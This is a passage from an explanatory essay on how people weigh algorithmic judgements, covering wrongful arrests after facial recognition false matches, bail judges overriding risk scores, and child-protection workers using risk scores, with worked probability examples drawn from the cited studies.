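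A casino instead compares many visitors with a shorter list of banned people, but the multiplication is the same. Suppose 10,000 people a day walk past the cameras, the list has 2,000 names and the false match rate is 1 in 10 million. The software makes 20 million comparisons a day and raises two false alerts. If one banned person comes back each week and the cameras catch him, only one alert in 15 is right. With a false match rate of 1 in a billion, about 88% would be right. A guard can't tell from the number on the screen which false match rate applies.

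These calculations use an average false match rate, but some people have a much higher one. A man who looks like a banned customer and gambles every week can set off a false alert on each visit. The ACLU, a civil liberties group that represents several people in such cases, notes in *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (2026) that tests have repeatedly found higher false match rates for people of colour, women, older people and young people. Blurred pictures also make false matches more likely because they show less of the detail that distinguishes faces.

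### Weighing the licence

Bayes' rule also shows how much Killinger's licence should have counted. If we take the software's claim at face value and assume a 99.9% chance that he was the banned man, the odds are 999 to 1.

If Killinger was an innocent customer, we would expect him to have a valid licence in a name other than the banned man's. Suppose nine in ten such customers carry one. If he was the banned man, he must have got a second genuine licence with his own face on it, from an office that demands proof of identity, while keeping the first. Suppose one trespasser in 10,000 has managed that. The licence is then 9,000 times as likely if the match is wrong, so the odds that he is the banned man fall from 999 to 0.11, a probability of 10%.

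The fraud rate of one in 10,000 is a guess. If it were one in 1,000, the chance would be about 53%, so the answer depends heavily on the fraud rate when the starting figure is as high as 99.9%. The rate hardly matters with the starting odds of the first casino in the example, where one alert in 15 was correct, because the chance falls below one in 10,000 with either guess.

The men's physical descriptions were also evidence, but the two sides disagree about how closely they matched. According to the complaint, Killinger was four inches taller and 50 pounds heavier than the banned man, and had blue eyes instead of hazel. The complaint also lists him as five years younger in one passage and seven years younger in another. Jager's report called the recorded details fairly similar and attributed the difference in eye colour to lighting.

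He had a point about the eyes, and weight can change a lot after somebody gets a licence. Height is better evidence because adults don't grow four inches. Suppose a man's height differs that much from the height on his own licence in 1% of cases, perhaps through a clerical error, and from the height on another man's licence in 30%. The difference is 30 times as likely if the match is wrong, so it would cut the remaining 10% chance that the match is right to about 0.4%. The software compared only faces, so it hadn't already taken height into account.

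Jager counted the resemblance he saw between the photographs as a second opinion, but it added little to the software's match. The software searches for similar faces, so its false matches also tend to look alike. If the pictures look like the same man to an officer in 95% of correct matches and 80% of false ones, his impression multiplies the odds that the match is correct by only about 1.2.

The officer also had to consider how much harm each mistake would do. Wrongly releasing a trespasser would have meant letting a man who had once fallen asleep in a casino go home. Because he was wrongly arrested, Killinger spent most of a day in jail, paid a lawyer about $1,800 and, he says, had months of shoulder pain. If the wrongful arrest is ten times as bad, the officer should let him go whenever the odds of a correct match are below 10 to 1, or about 91%. Before deciding, the officer could also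 have checked the player's card and the casino's records, which would have taken a few minutes.

Following the match despite all this looks like automation bias, although Jager's superiors and colleagues encouraged it. Biometric Update reports that city filings described the casino's software as "so reliable" that officers asked the Peppermill for help identifying suspects. Jager testified that police custom was to accept matches from reputable businesses. A reputation for reliability is evidence of accuracy if someone has counted the false matches, but otherwise it may only mean that few people managed to prove a match wrong.

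### Can reviewers catch a false match by eye?

Many organisations rely on a person to check each match before anyone acts on it. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) describes a study, led by David Dobolyi of the University of Colorado, in which nearly 4,000 people took a standard face recognition test. The researchers compared people's judgements of similarity with those of six commercial and open-source systems. People varied widely in ability, and those who scored highest agreed most with the algorithms.

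Dobolyi concludes that an average person may be no better than a given model, and that organisations should measure their reviewers' ability as they would the software's. But the study, as described, measured how closely people agreed with the software, not how many false matches they caught. Close agreement may even be a drawback in a reviewer, because someone whose judgments match the software's is likely to be right when it is right but may also accept the same lookalikes.

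Carragher and Hancock (2023) tested this kind of human review in *Simulated automated facial recognition systems as decision-aids in forensic face matching tasks*. In five experiments, people decided whether two pictures showed the same person after seeing the decision of a simulated system that was right more than 90% of the time. They were more accurate with the system's help than alone, but less accurate than the system by itself, because they overruled many of its correct decisions and missed many of its errors. This happened even when the researchers made the system err on pairs that people working alone got right more than 89% of the time.

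If a system is right on 95 of 100 pairs, it makes five errors. A person who corrects three of those errors but also overrules four correct decisions reduces the number of right answers to 94.

Experience alone doesn't seem to help. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues asked people to look for a target in lists of candidates that an algorithm had picked from a large passport database. Participants made errors on more than half of the adult targets. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, while specially trained facial examiners did 20 percentage points better.

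The most encouraging result comes from *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (2018). Phillips, Yates and colleagues gave 184 people 20 difficult pairs of pictures and asked them to rate how sure they were that each pair showed the same face. The researchers then calculated each person's AUROC.

| | Number of people | Median AUROC |
|---|---|---|
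| Facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
| Facial reviewers, who make quicker comparisons | 30 | 0.87 |
| Super-recognisers, who have exceptional natural ability | 13 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |
| Best algorithm | – | 0.96 |
| One facial examiner combined with the best algorithm | – | 1.00 |

The researchers combined an examiner's scores with the algorithm's by putting them on the same scale and averaging them. The combined scores typically produced a perfect ranking, which neither achieved alone. The test had only 20 pairs, which makes a perfect ranking easier to reach, and the algorithms date from 2017 or earlier. Still, the result suggests that examiners and algorithms make partly different mistakes.

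Carragher and Hancock's participants made the final decisions themselves, whereas Phillips and colleagues averaged the judgements by formula. The two studies also tested different people, so comparing their results can't separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the formula. Neither experiment closely resembles the security office in Reno. The guards and police there weren't trained examiners, but they didn't need to be, because the decisive evidence was a licence they could have read without comparing any faces.

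### A witness shown a lookalike

Police in Florida made a similar mistake, though they had more time to consider the match. In August 2024 they arrested Robert Dillon for allegedly trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home in Fort Myers. A sheriff's office employee had run grainy surveillance pictures through a facial recognition system, which returned Dillon as a possible match. *Florida Man Sues Police Over Facial Recognition Arrest (2026)*, from the legal information site Recording Law, puts the score at 93%. Police arrested Dillon eight months after the 2023 match, according to Waagmeester (2026) in *Florida law enforcement relied too heavily on AI, falsely arrested a suspect*.

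The police also had evidence from a restaurant employee, who picked Dillon's photograph out of a line-up. His lawyers at the ACLU object that this evidence was hardly independent. The software had chosen Dillon because he looked like the man in the pictures, and the others in the line-up were only fillers.

Suppose a witness picks the real culprit from six photographs 60% of the time. If the police suspect an innocent man for some reason unrelated to his face, the witness might pick him one time in six, so a pick multiplies the odds that the suspect is guilty by 3.6. If software selected the innocent man as a lookalike, the witness might pick him 45% of the time, so a pick multiplies the odds by only 1.3.

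Evidence unrelated to Dillon's face pointed against the match. An employee had called the suspect a "regular" at the restaurant, but Dillon had told police he had never been to the city, and a search of licence plate cameras found no sign of his car nearby. His lawyers say that police left all this out when they asked a judge for a warrant. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) says police let software "stand in for an investigation", though the claims in Dillon's lawsuit are still allegations.

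In July 2025, US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee, at gunpoint while she was babysitting four children (TechSpot, *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake launches $10 million*, 2026). Police in Fargo, North Dakota, had obtained the warrant. Her lawsuit alleges that they treated a facial recognition result as sufficient grounds for arrest without corroborating it (McConvey, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months in jail*, 2026).

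In June 2026 the ACLU counted 15 people known to have been wrongfully arrested in the United States after a false match. The ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance on facial recognition technology* names Killinger, Dillon and Lipps among them. The count can't provide an error rate because it leaves out the searches that led to the right person, the false matches that officers dismissed and any wrongful arrests that never came to light.

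### What the police should have done, and the lawsuits

American police already had guidance against treating a match as proof. Biometric Update's *Nevada facial recognition project draws scrutiny over privacy, police oversight* describes a federal policy template under which search results are advisory. They are not positive identification, and they don't establish probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, without further investigation. Reno's police had no policy on the technology.

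Jager testified in January 2026 that the arrest should never have happened, because such a match needed corroboration and there was none, according to Killinger's amended complaint, which Biometric Update quotes. He apologised to Killinger at the deposition and acknowledged that he had received no training in facial recognition, This Is Reno reports. The department held a training session in September 2025, after Killinger sued.

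The casino settled with Killinger for an undisclosed sum. In March 2026 a federal judge, Miranda Du, allowed him to add the city to his lawsuit. She also ruled that qualified immunity, which protects officials who haven't broken clearly established law, covered Jager for the arrest itself. Claims against Jager for excessive force, malicious prosecution and fabricating evidence continued, according to Our Town Reno. The ACLU and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, took up the case in September, as Burt reported in *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR* (2026). By October the city's liability depended on how it had trained its officers, according to Burt's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (2026).

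A federal judge in Kentucky was less lenient in November 2026 and let a wrongful-arrest lawsuit against a detective go ahead. Police there had jailed Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud after a false match, and prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge held that the constitution forbids arrests based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI" and refused the detective immunity at this stage. The ruling doesn't decide whether the detective is liable.

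## Bail decisions: judges who override a risk score

The police in Reno followed a match that they should have overridden. Bail judges in one large American city, by contrast, overrode a computer's recommendation in 18% of cases, and about nine in ten of these judges would have had better results by letting the risk score choose whom to release.

A bail judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant can go home until the trial. Many courts give the judge a score for the risk of pretrial misconduct, which means failing to appear in court or being arrested again. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) estimated that if an algorithm made the decision by itself, every category of crime, including violent crime, could fall while racial disparities also shrank. Alternatively, the jail population could fall by 42% with no change in crime,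 a result that Albright (2025) cites in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*.

That comparison was between an algorithm and judges working alone. In practice, courts usually let the judge override the score, so it also matters whether the overrides help.

### What the judges knew

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's algorithm adds up points for facts such as the defendant's age, past convictions, pending charges and probation status. It converts the totals into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention if the new-arrest score is 6 and release otherwise. About 16% of cases had a new-arrest score of 6.

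The judge receives a report with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them. The report also contains facts that the algorithm doesn't use, such as the defendant's race, address and telephone number, the details of the charge, and any warning from a court officer about mental illness or a threat to the victim. Judges generally decide from this report before the hearing, which is held by video and lasts less than five minutes. By law, they may consider only facts that bear on the risk of misconduct, and they may not use bail to punish someone.

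The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain. The recommendations still influenced them somewhat, since the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the point where the recommendation switched from release to detention.

Misconduct can be unlikely even when the algorithm recommends detention. Among the people whom the judges released, those with a recommendation to detain were 14.8 percentage points more likely to commit misconduct than the others. Given the overall rate of 15.9%, that is roughly 29% compared with 14%, so about seven in ten of the lenient overrides ended without misconduct. A judge who remembered those cases might credit her own skill at spotting the algorithm's mistakes, even though most released defendants avoid misconduct regardless of who chooses them.

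### Why nobody can simply count the mistakes

If a judge detains someone, nobody finds out whether that person would have come to court. The outcome is known only for the people the judge released, who weren't chosen at random. This is called the selective labels problem. The pneumonia data had a similar gap, because the records included nobody treated at home.

The problem affects judges as well as researchers. McKay (2025) points out in *Who decides?* that a judge's mistakes are visible only when she was lenient. Experience can therefore teach her which releases went wrong, but not which detentions were unnecessary.

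Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 14 of the 80 commit misconduct, a rate of 17.5%. The algorithm would also have released 80 people. The judge released 70 of them, nine of whom committed misconduct, and detained the other ten. If all ten would have behaved, the algorithm's rate would be 9 out of 80, or about 11%. If all ten would have committed misconduct, it would be 19 out of 80, or about 24%. The judge could therefore be much worse than the algorithm or much better. When Angelova and colleagues used these two extreme assumptions to fill in the missing outcomes in the real data, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%.

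Judges also differ in how strict they are, and release rates in the city ranged from just above 70% to over 95%. A lenient judge may agree with the algorithm about which defendants are riskier but override a recommendation to detain because she accepts more risk. To separate skill from strictness, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she releases 80% of defendants, they compare her choices with releasing the 80% who have the lowest risk scores. However strict she is, her misconduct rate can then differ from the algorithm's only if she disagrees with it about who is riskier.

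### How the researchers filled the gap

About 60 judges covered the court day and night in rotating shifts, so people arrested at the same time and place were assigned to judges almost at random. If two judges release the same share of defendants and those released by one behave worse, the reason is probably whom she chose to release rather than a riskier group of defendants.

This near-random assignment lets the researchers estimate the missing outcomes for a whole group, though not for any one person. Suppose that, among defendants with scores at or below some cut-off, judges who release 80% see misconduct in 12% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it in 13%. Extending this trend in a straight line to judges who release 100% gives 14%. A judge who released everybody would have no missing outcomes, so 14% is an estimate of the misconduct rate for the whole group. It is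 also the estimated rate if the algorithm released everyone in the group.

Angelova and colleagues repeated this for many cut-offs and joined the results with straight lines, which gave them the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate they needed. Following the algorithm's actual recommendations would release 84.5% of defendants, with an estimated misconduct rate of 13.8%. A judge who releases 84.5% of defendants and has a misconduct rate of 16% is therefore 2.2 percentage points worse than the algorithm.

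Extending a line beyond the data is risky, but here the distance was often short because at most cut-offs many judges released nearly everyone. The researchers also tried extending the line only as far as the most lenient judge and using the extreme assumptions for the few remaining defendants.

Finally, they corrected for chance, because a few unlucky releases can make a good judge look bad if she has decided only a hundred or so cases. The corrected figures are reliable enough to estimate what share of judges do worse than the algorithm, but generally not to tell which judges those are.

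### Most overrides made things worse

At the same release rates, the judges' decisions led to a misconduct rate that was on average 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's. That is an increase of about 15%, or roughly 300 additional offences a year. The standard error is 0.5 points, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. The version that Angelova and colleagues published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 has the same figures. At least 87% did worse under the more cautious extrapolation. The share rose to 95% against a more sophisticated machine-learning model built from the same inputs.

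The researchers also compared the judges with a lottery that releases the same share of defendants at random. They estimate that for 69% of the judges, the defendants they released had a higher misconduct rate than the lottery's would have. This is one of the study's least certain results. The standard error is 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anything from about 40% to nearly all. The lottery's misconduct rate is the estimated rate for all defendants. That estimate is 14.7%, with a standard error of 1 point, and isn't far below the actual rate of 15.9%.

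The estimate that 10% of judges, or about six, were successful is also uncertain. Its standard error is 6 points, so the true share could be close to zero. But some judges do seem to be consistently better than others. When the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, performance in the first half predicted performance in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after correction for noise. Luck would not persist like that, but the correlation doesn't prove that the best judges beat the algorithm.

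Other research on bail gives a less clear picture. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports a randomised trial of a different risk score. Giving a judge the score did not make cash bail decisions more accurate, and replacing the judge with the score made them less accurate. This is compatible with the earlier result if the judge belonged to a skilled minority. The score may also have been worse than the earlier one.

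A study by the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?* This isn't the share of judges who predict less accurately than an algorithm, because a judge can avoid systematic mistakes and still be less accurate. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of research on judges and AI, concludes that such algorithms have so far changed judges' bail and sentencing decisions only modestly, if at all.

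### What the better judges did differently

To find out what separates good overriders from bad ones, Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a weaker group, who were at least 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm, and a better group containing everyone else. The better group is therefore larger than the successful 10% and probably includes some judges who were no better than the algorithm. On average, the better group's misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points below the algorithm's, while the weaker group's was 3.5 points above.

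The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and at similar risk scores. They also treated the facts the algorithm uses in much the same way. For example, both were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release a defendant who was on probation or parole than the defendant's risk score alone would suggest.

Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated overrides based on special facts from those that only weigh the same facts differently. Angelova and colleagues partly did so. They trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the algorithm's own inputs, then estimated the misconduct rate if the judges had always followed these predictable habits. The estimated rate was almost the same for both groups, and slightly higher than the algorithm's. The better judges' actual decisions led to less misconduct than their habits would have, and the weaker judges' decisions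 led to more.

For the weaker group, predictable use of the algorithm's inputs explains 0.7 of the 3.5 additional points of misconduct. Adding the other facts in the report raises this to 1.0. Most of the additional misconduct therefore came from decisions that nobody could have predicted from the file, such as treating similar defendants differently.

Some of the weaker judges' errors were more systematic. These judges were less likely than the better group to release people who had no telephone number or had an out-of-state address, although neither fact is a good predictor of misconduct. They were more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, or people about whom a court officer had noted an aggravating factor, although both predict misconduct. A missing telephone number is therefore not a broken-leg case, because it should hardly change the odds of misconduct,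 even though the judge can see it and the formula leaves it out.

Weaker judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant. Some judges heard a case in which a person on pretrial release, usually granted by a different judge, was accused of a homicide or another very serious violent crime. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate for other defendants dropped by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate barely changed. The additional detentions were concentrated among defendants the algorithm recommended releasing. Among all judges, the release rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants.

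How the better judges beat the algorithm is less clear. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better group said they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and financial resources, and less to demographic facts such as race. But adding the other facts in the written report to the model of their decisions explained almost none of their advantage over the algorithm. They may have combined those facts in ways the model didn't capture, or relied on something the researchers didn't record.

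They may also owe part of their success to the conditions they set for release. They were 9.3 percentage points more likely than the weaker judges to require drug or alcohol treatment or similar conditions, and 12.8 points more likely to order supervision. The weaker judges set money bail more often. If treatment and supervision prevent misconduct, as intensive care prevented deaths among the asthma patients, the defendants released by a judge who orders them will have a lower misconduct rate even if she is no better at predicting who is risky.

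A court couldn't easily identify the better judges from their backgrounds. The better judges were no more experienced than the others, and they didn't differ clearly in gender, race, political party or legal training. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but the standard error is 12 points and the researchers tested several characteristics, so the difference could be due to chance.

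### Were the judges pursuing other aims?

All of these results count a judge as wrong if the people she releases commit more misconduct than the people the algorithm would have released. But she might have had other goals. For example, she might release a mother of young children rather than a slightly less risky single man, because jailing the mother would also harm her children.

Angelova and colleagues reply that the law doesn't allow this, since judges may detain someone only for the risk of misconduct. Judges may have pursued other aims anyway, so the researchers also tested several of those.

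The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new arrests or only arrests for violence. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of the judges still did worse than the algorithm. These findings make it less likely that the judges did worse only because they tolerated missed court dates in order to prevent serious crimes.

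A trade-off between accuracy and racial fairness doesn't explain the weaker judges' results. About a third of the judges produced smaller racial gaps than the algorithm among defendants with the same potential for misconduct, but these tended to be the more accurate judges.

Finally, the judges might have favoured certain kinds of people. If they were lenient towards the young, for instance, they could look inaccurate overall and still choose well within each age group. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison within groups defined by race, age, education and the severity of the charge. In every group, at least 74% of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

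These tests make it unlikely that the other aims explain the whole result. They don't rule out every such aim, because none of the groups separates defendants who are parents from those who aren't, or defendants who would lose a job from those who wouldn't. But concern for defendants' families wouldn't explain why release rates fell for a few shifts after an unrelated violent crime and then recovered.

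Albright suggests another possible motive. After a notorious case, judges may expect more blame if someone they release commits a crime. Detaining more people then protects the judge, even if she hasn't changed her mind about anyone's risk.

### When a recommendation works without new information

Albright found evidence for this kind of motive in Kentucky, which scored defendants with a fixed checklist from March 2011 to June 2013. A new charge while another case was pending added 7 points. An earlier failure to appear, earlier misdemeanour convictions and a history of drug or alcohol abuse added 2 each. A defendant with all four had 13 points, which counted as moderate risk. An earlier felony conviction added one more point and made that defendant high risk. The judges decided by telephone and heard only whether the risk was low, moderate or high.

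A law that took effect in June 2011 recommended that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the checklist stayed the same. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from a starting level of 31%, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants. Since the recommendation gave judges no new information about risk, the rise suggests that recommendations also influence judges in other ways.

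The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so part of the increase could have come from judges using it for the first time. To measure this part, Albright compared defendants just below and just above each boundary between risk levels. The table shows how much more often those below the boundary avoided money bail.

| Boundary | Did the recommendation differ across it? | Gap before the law | Gap after the law |
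|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to high (13 to 14 points) | Only after the law | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |
| Low to moderate (5 to 6 points) | Never | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |

At the lower boundary, where only the risk label differed, the gap before the law was already 80% as large as the gap afterwards. This implies that judges had been using the labels in about 80% of cases. At the upper boundary, the gap grew by 6.2 points. After allowing for the remaining 20% of cases, Albright attributes between 4.6 and 6.2 points to the recommendation itself. Among defendants just above the boundary, 16% avoided money bail, so this is an increase of 30% to 40% relative to that rate.

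As a further check, Albright looked at people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. The judges hardly needed a label to know that these people were low risk, yet the share who avoided money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made leniency safer for judges, because they could say they had followed the legislature's advice if a released defendant committed a crime. The results fit this account, but Albright didn't measure blame directly. The law also required judges to give a reason for departing from the recommendation, which may have discouraged some overrides even though a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. Some judges may also have felt that they ought to follow the law's advice.

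Elections provide more evidence that judges respond to the threat of blame. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that just before a re-election vote, judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to their usual decisions shortly afterwards. Misconduct rates changed little, so following the algorithm more closely did not noticeably improve results.

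## Child protection: screening calls with a faulty score and with a working one

Child protection workers often have only minutes to decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. If they dismiss the wrong report, a child may be badly hurt or killed. But investigations can be intrusive and traumatic for families, and agencies don't have enough staff to visit everyone. Some American counties therefore give workers a risk score from 1 to 20. Most of the bail judges did worse than their algorithm when they overrode it, but the evidence on child protection workers is more favourable, even from a period when many of the scores they were given were wrong.

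### The Allegheny score and its fault

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. A call worker hears the allegation and can look up hundreds of items in the county's records, such as earlier reports about the family and the adults' criminal history. The tool condenses these records into a score.

The original version used two models. One predicted whether the county would remove the child from home, and the other predicted whether someone would report the child again. Each model ranked children in 20 bands, and the worker saw the highest score that either model gave any child in the family. If one child scored 12 for removal and 15 for a new report, and a sibling scored 9 and 10, the worker saw 15.

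If any child had a removal score of 18 or more, the tool marked the case as a mandatory investigation. The worker could still dismiss the case with a supervisor's approval.

The county later found that some database queries had wrongly returned zero, so a family with several earlier reports could look as if it had none. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) compared the scores that workers saw on 10,946 calls with scores recalculated afterwards. The displayed score was too low in 53% of cases, too high in 24% and correct in 22%, though most errors were small.

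### What workers did with the wrong scores

The same researchers had first analysed the fault two years earlier, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020). They studied 11,802 calls from August 2016 to December 2017. They left out families already under investigation and calls that the law required the county to investigate, because the workers had no choice in those cases.

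The tool influenced which cases workers investigated. They investigated about 45% of cases both before and after its introduction, but among cases with a corrected removal score of 18 or more, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

But the screeners didn't always follow the tool. They investigated 66% of the cases it marked as mandatory, and only 57% of those it marked by mistake. This difference is weak evidence that they recognised the mistakes, because wrong marks were rare. Fogliato and colleagues found only 41 in a slightly smaller set of calls, and with so few cases, the 57% rate has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

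Their more detailed analysis suggests some automation bias. Among cases with similar corrected scores and allegations, a wrong mark seemed to make an investigation more likely, and those investigations seemed less likely to result in help for the family. Neither finding met the researchers' 1% threshold for statistical significance.

The evidence is stronger for scores that were too low. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers investigated nearly 60% of the cases where it was an underestimate and about 30% of the others. The additional investigations were often justified. After investigation, the county accepted more than half of the families for services when the score was an underestimate, compared with 15% when it was not.

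The tool failed to mark 1,958 of the 2,849 cases it should have marked as mandatory, but workers still investigated the unmarked cases at about the same rate as the correctly marked ones.

### Did they notice the errors?

These results could occur without anyone noticing a wrong score. Suppose a worker never looks at the score and investigates 60% of families with a long history of reports and 30% of families with a short one. Families with underestimated scores tend to have longer histories than their scores suggest, so this worker would also investigate them more often. The tool changed decisions overall, so workers didn't all ignore it, but the data can't show how often someone saw a 12 and realised it should have been a 17.

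The errors also weren't random, since the researchers could partly predict their size from other facts about the case. Among cases with the same corrected score, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high if the displayed score was too low as if it was correct. Workers who blindly followed the score would have investigated fewer of the cases with low displayed scores. The families with underestimated scores were also more likely to need services after an investigation, so they were probably at higher risk than even the corrected score indicated. Workers seem to have recognised that risk, though they may not have known the score was wrong.

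The corrected score is only a prediction, so a worker who departed from it wasn't necessarily wrong. The county later stopped using the model that predicted new reports, because high scores could reflect things other than serious abuse and neglect, as its human services department explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024). The decision to offer services is a better check, but it exists only for families the workers chose to investigate. The bail data had the same gap. Neither analysis measured whether children came to harm.

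The study provides little evidence about very large errors, because only 10% of the cases that should have been marked as mandatory had a score that was off by more than 5 points. Most of the others still had a fairly high score, which would have alerted the worker anyway.

### Access to independent information

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well partly because they could still open the original records. A faulty query changed the score but not the records, so workers could see the earlier reports that the tool had missed. They could also draw on the call itself, which the tool didn't use. Many workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to interpret the records without it. Workers hired later might not be as good at interpreting them on their own.

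A second source can reveal a mistake only if it doesn't contain the same mistake. Suppose a low score is right nine times out of ten, or odds of 9 to 1. A worker opens the original records and finds three earlier reports, a history that is 20 times as common when a low score is wrong as when it is right. The odds that the score is right fall to 0.45 to 1, a 31% chance. If she had instead read a summary produced by the faulty query, it would have listed no reports whether the score was right or wrong. The odds would have stayed at 9 to 1, though she might have felt more confident after checking.

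It isn't clear whether the tool should have displayed its inputs. If it had, a worker might have spotted a zero that couldn't be right, or she might have trusted it and not opened the records. The researchers couldn't vary workers' training or what they saw, so their explanation is plausible but untested.

Workers also have to use the information they can access. According to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), Allegheny's call workers could already look up the records before 2016, but the county gave them little guidance on how to weigh what they found and couldn't check whether they had looked. The workers also didn't find out what happened to the families afterwards, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

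### A randomised trial with a working score

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) tested a similar tool in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. The trial covered 4,681 children. A computer randomly decided whether each household's scores would be available or hidden, and that decision also applied to later reports about the same family.

Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports. After someone read out the allegation, a team member looked up the score, and the team talked until it reached a unanimous decision. Discussions averaged about 20 minutes. The teams could ignore the tool, but they wrote down the score in at least 73% of cases where it was available.

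The tool predicted whether the county would remove a child from home within two years. A score of 15 corresponded to a 14% chance of removal and a score of 20 to a 48% chance. The tool ranked children fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.76. It relied mostly on the household's past involvement with child protection and had no information about the current allegation.

The teams therefore always had important information that the tool lacked. For example, a child with no history might get a low score, but the law required an investigation if the caller clearly alleged sexual abuse. This resembles a broken-leg case, except that the workers knew in advance which kind of fact the tool would miss. Their training included such examples.

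The researchers used statewide hospital records to measure harm to the children. Access to the score reduced injury admissions from about 17 per 100 children to 13, a fall of 21%. If the tool had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur in about 7% of such trials. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 43% to a rise of 2%.

The main measure combined six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment, including injuries, avoidable emergency visits and exposure to drugs. It improved by 0.05 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.046, just under the usual 5% threshold. The researchers chose the six outcomes before the trial, but not the method of combining them. Other methods gave similar estimates, with p-values between 0.045 and 0.10.

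The random assignment also had faults. The researchers excluded 238 children because a programming error had overwritten their assignment, and another 80 switched from hidden to visible scores during the trial. Under the most pessimistic assumption about those who switched, the improvement in the main measure shrinks to 0.041 and its p-value rises to 0.10. The trial is therefore good but not conclusive evidence that the tool reduced harm. It is still more direct evidence than Allegheny's, because it compares similar families and measures what happened to the children.

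### The same number of investigations, but different children

Teams investigated about 30% of children whether or not they could see the score. They also didn't investigate high-scoring children more often when they could see the score. In both groups, the share of children they investigated was nearly the same at every score.

This is possible even though children with high scores suffered more harm on average, because the score predicts the risk of removal, while the team has to decide whether an investigation would help. Among children with the highest score, 30% had already had an investigation in the previous year, so another might have added little. Some complaints about high-scoring families also didn't meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect. The pneumonia scores likewise didn't measure how much treatment helped.

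The improvement seems to have come from choosing better among children with similar scores. Without the tool, children with a score of 20 whom the teams chose not to investigate went on to have a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. With the tool, the figure was 0.1 (p = 0.07 for the difference).

The same pattern appeared across all scores. Among children the teams didn't investigate, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the tool was available. An investigation couldn't have protected these children, and random assignment had made the two groups similar at the start, so the teams with the tool had probably screened out lower-risk children. Investigators also found injuries in about 11% of the children they visited when the tool was available, compared with 6% when it wasn't.

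Child protection workers elsewhere have used risk scores differently. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, 2026) ran a randomised trial with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors there responded to high scores with more services and foster-care placements, and later reports of maltreatment fell. Haim and Vaithianathan (*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, 2026) studied a large western county where teams could see the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. They found that the tool slightly reduced investigations of low-risk reports but not of higher-risk ones, and that its influence faded over time.

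### Evidence from the discussion notes

Grimon and Mills looked for an explanation in the Colorado teams' meeting notes. When the score was available, the share of children whose notes mentioned siblings or custody rose from 59% to 63% (p = 0.059). The share whose notes included words about time or urgency, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", rose from 65% to 69% (p = 0.039).

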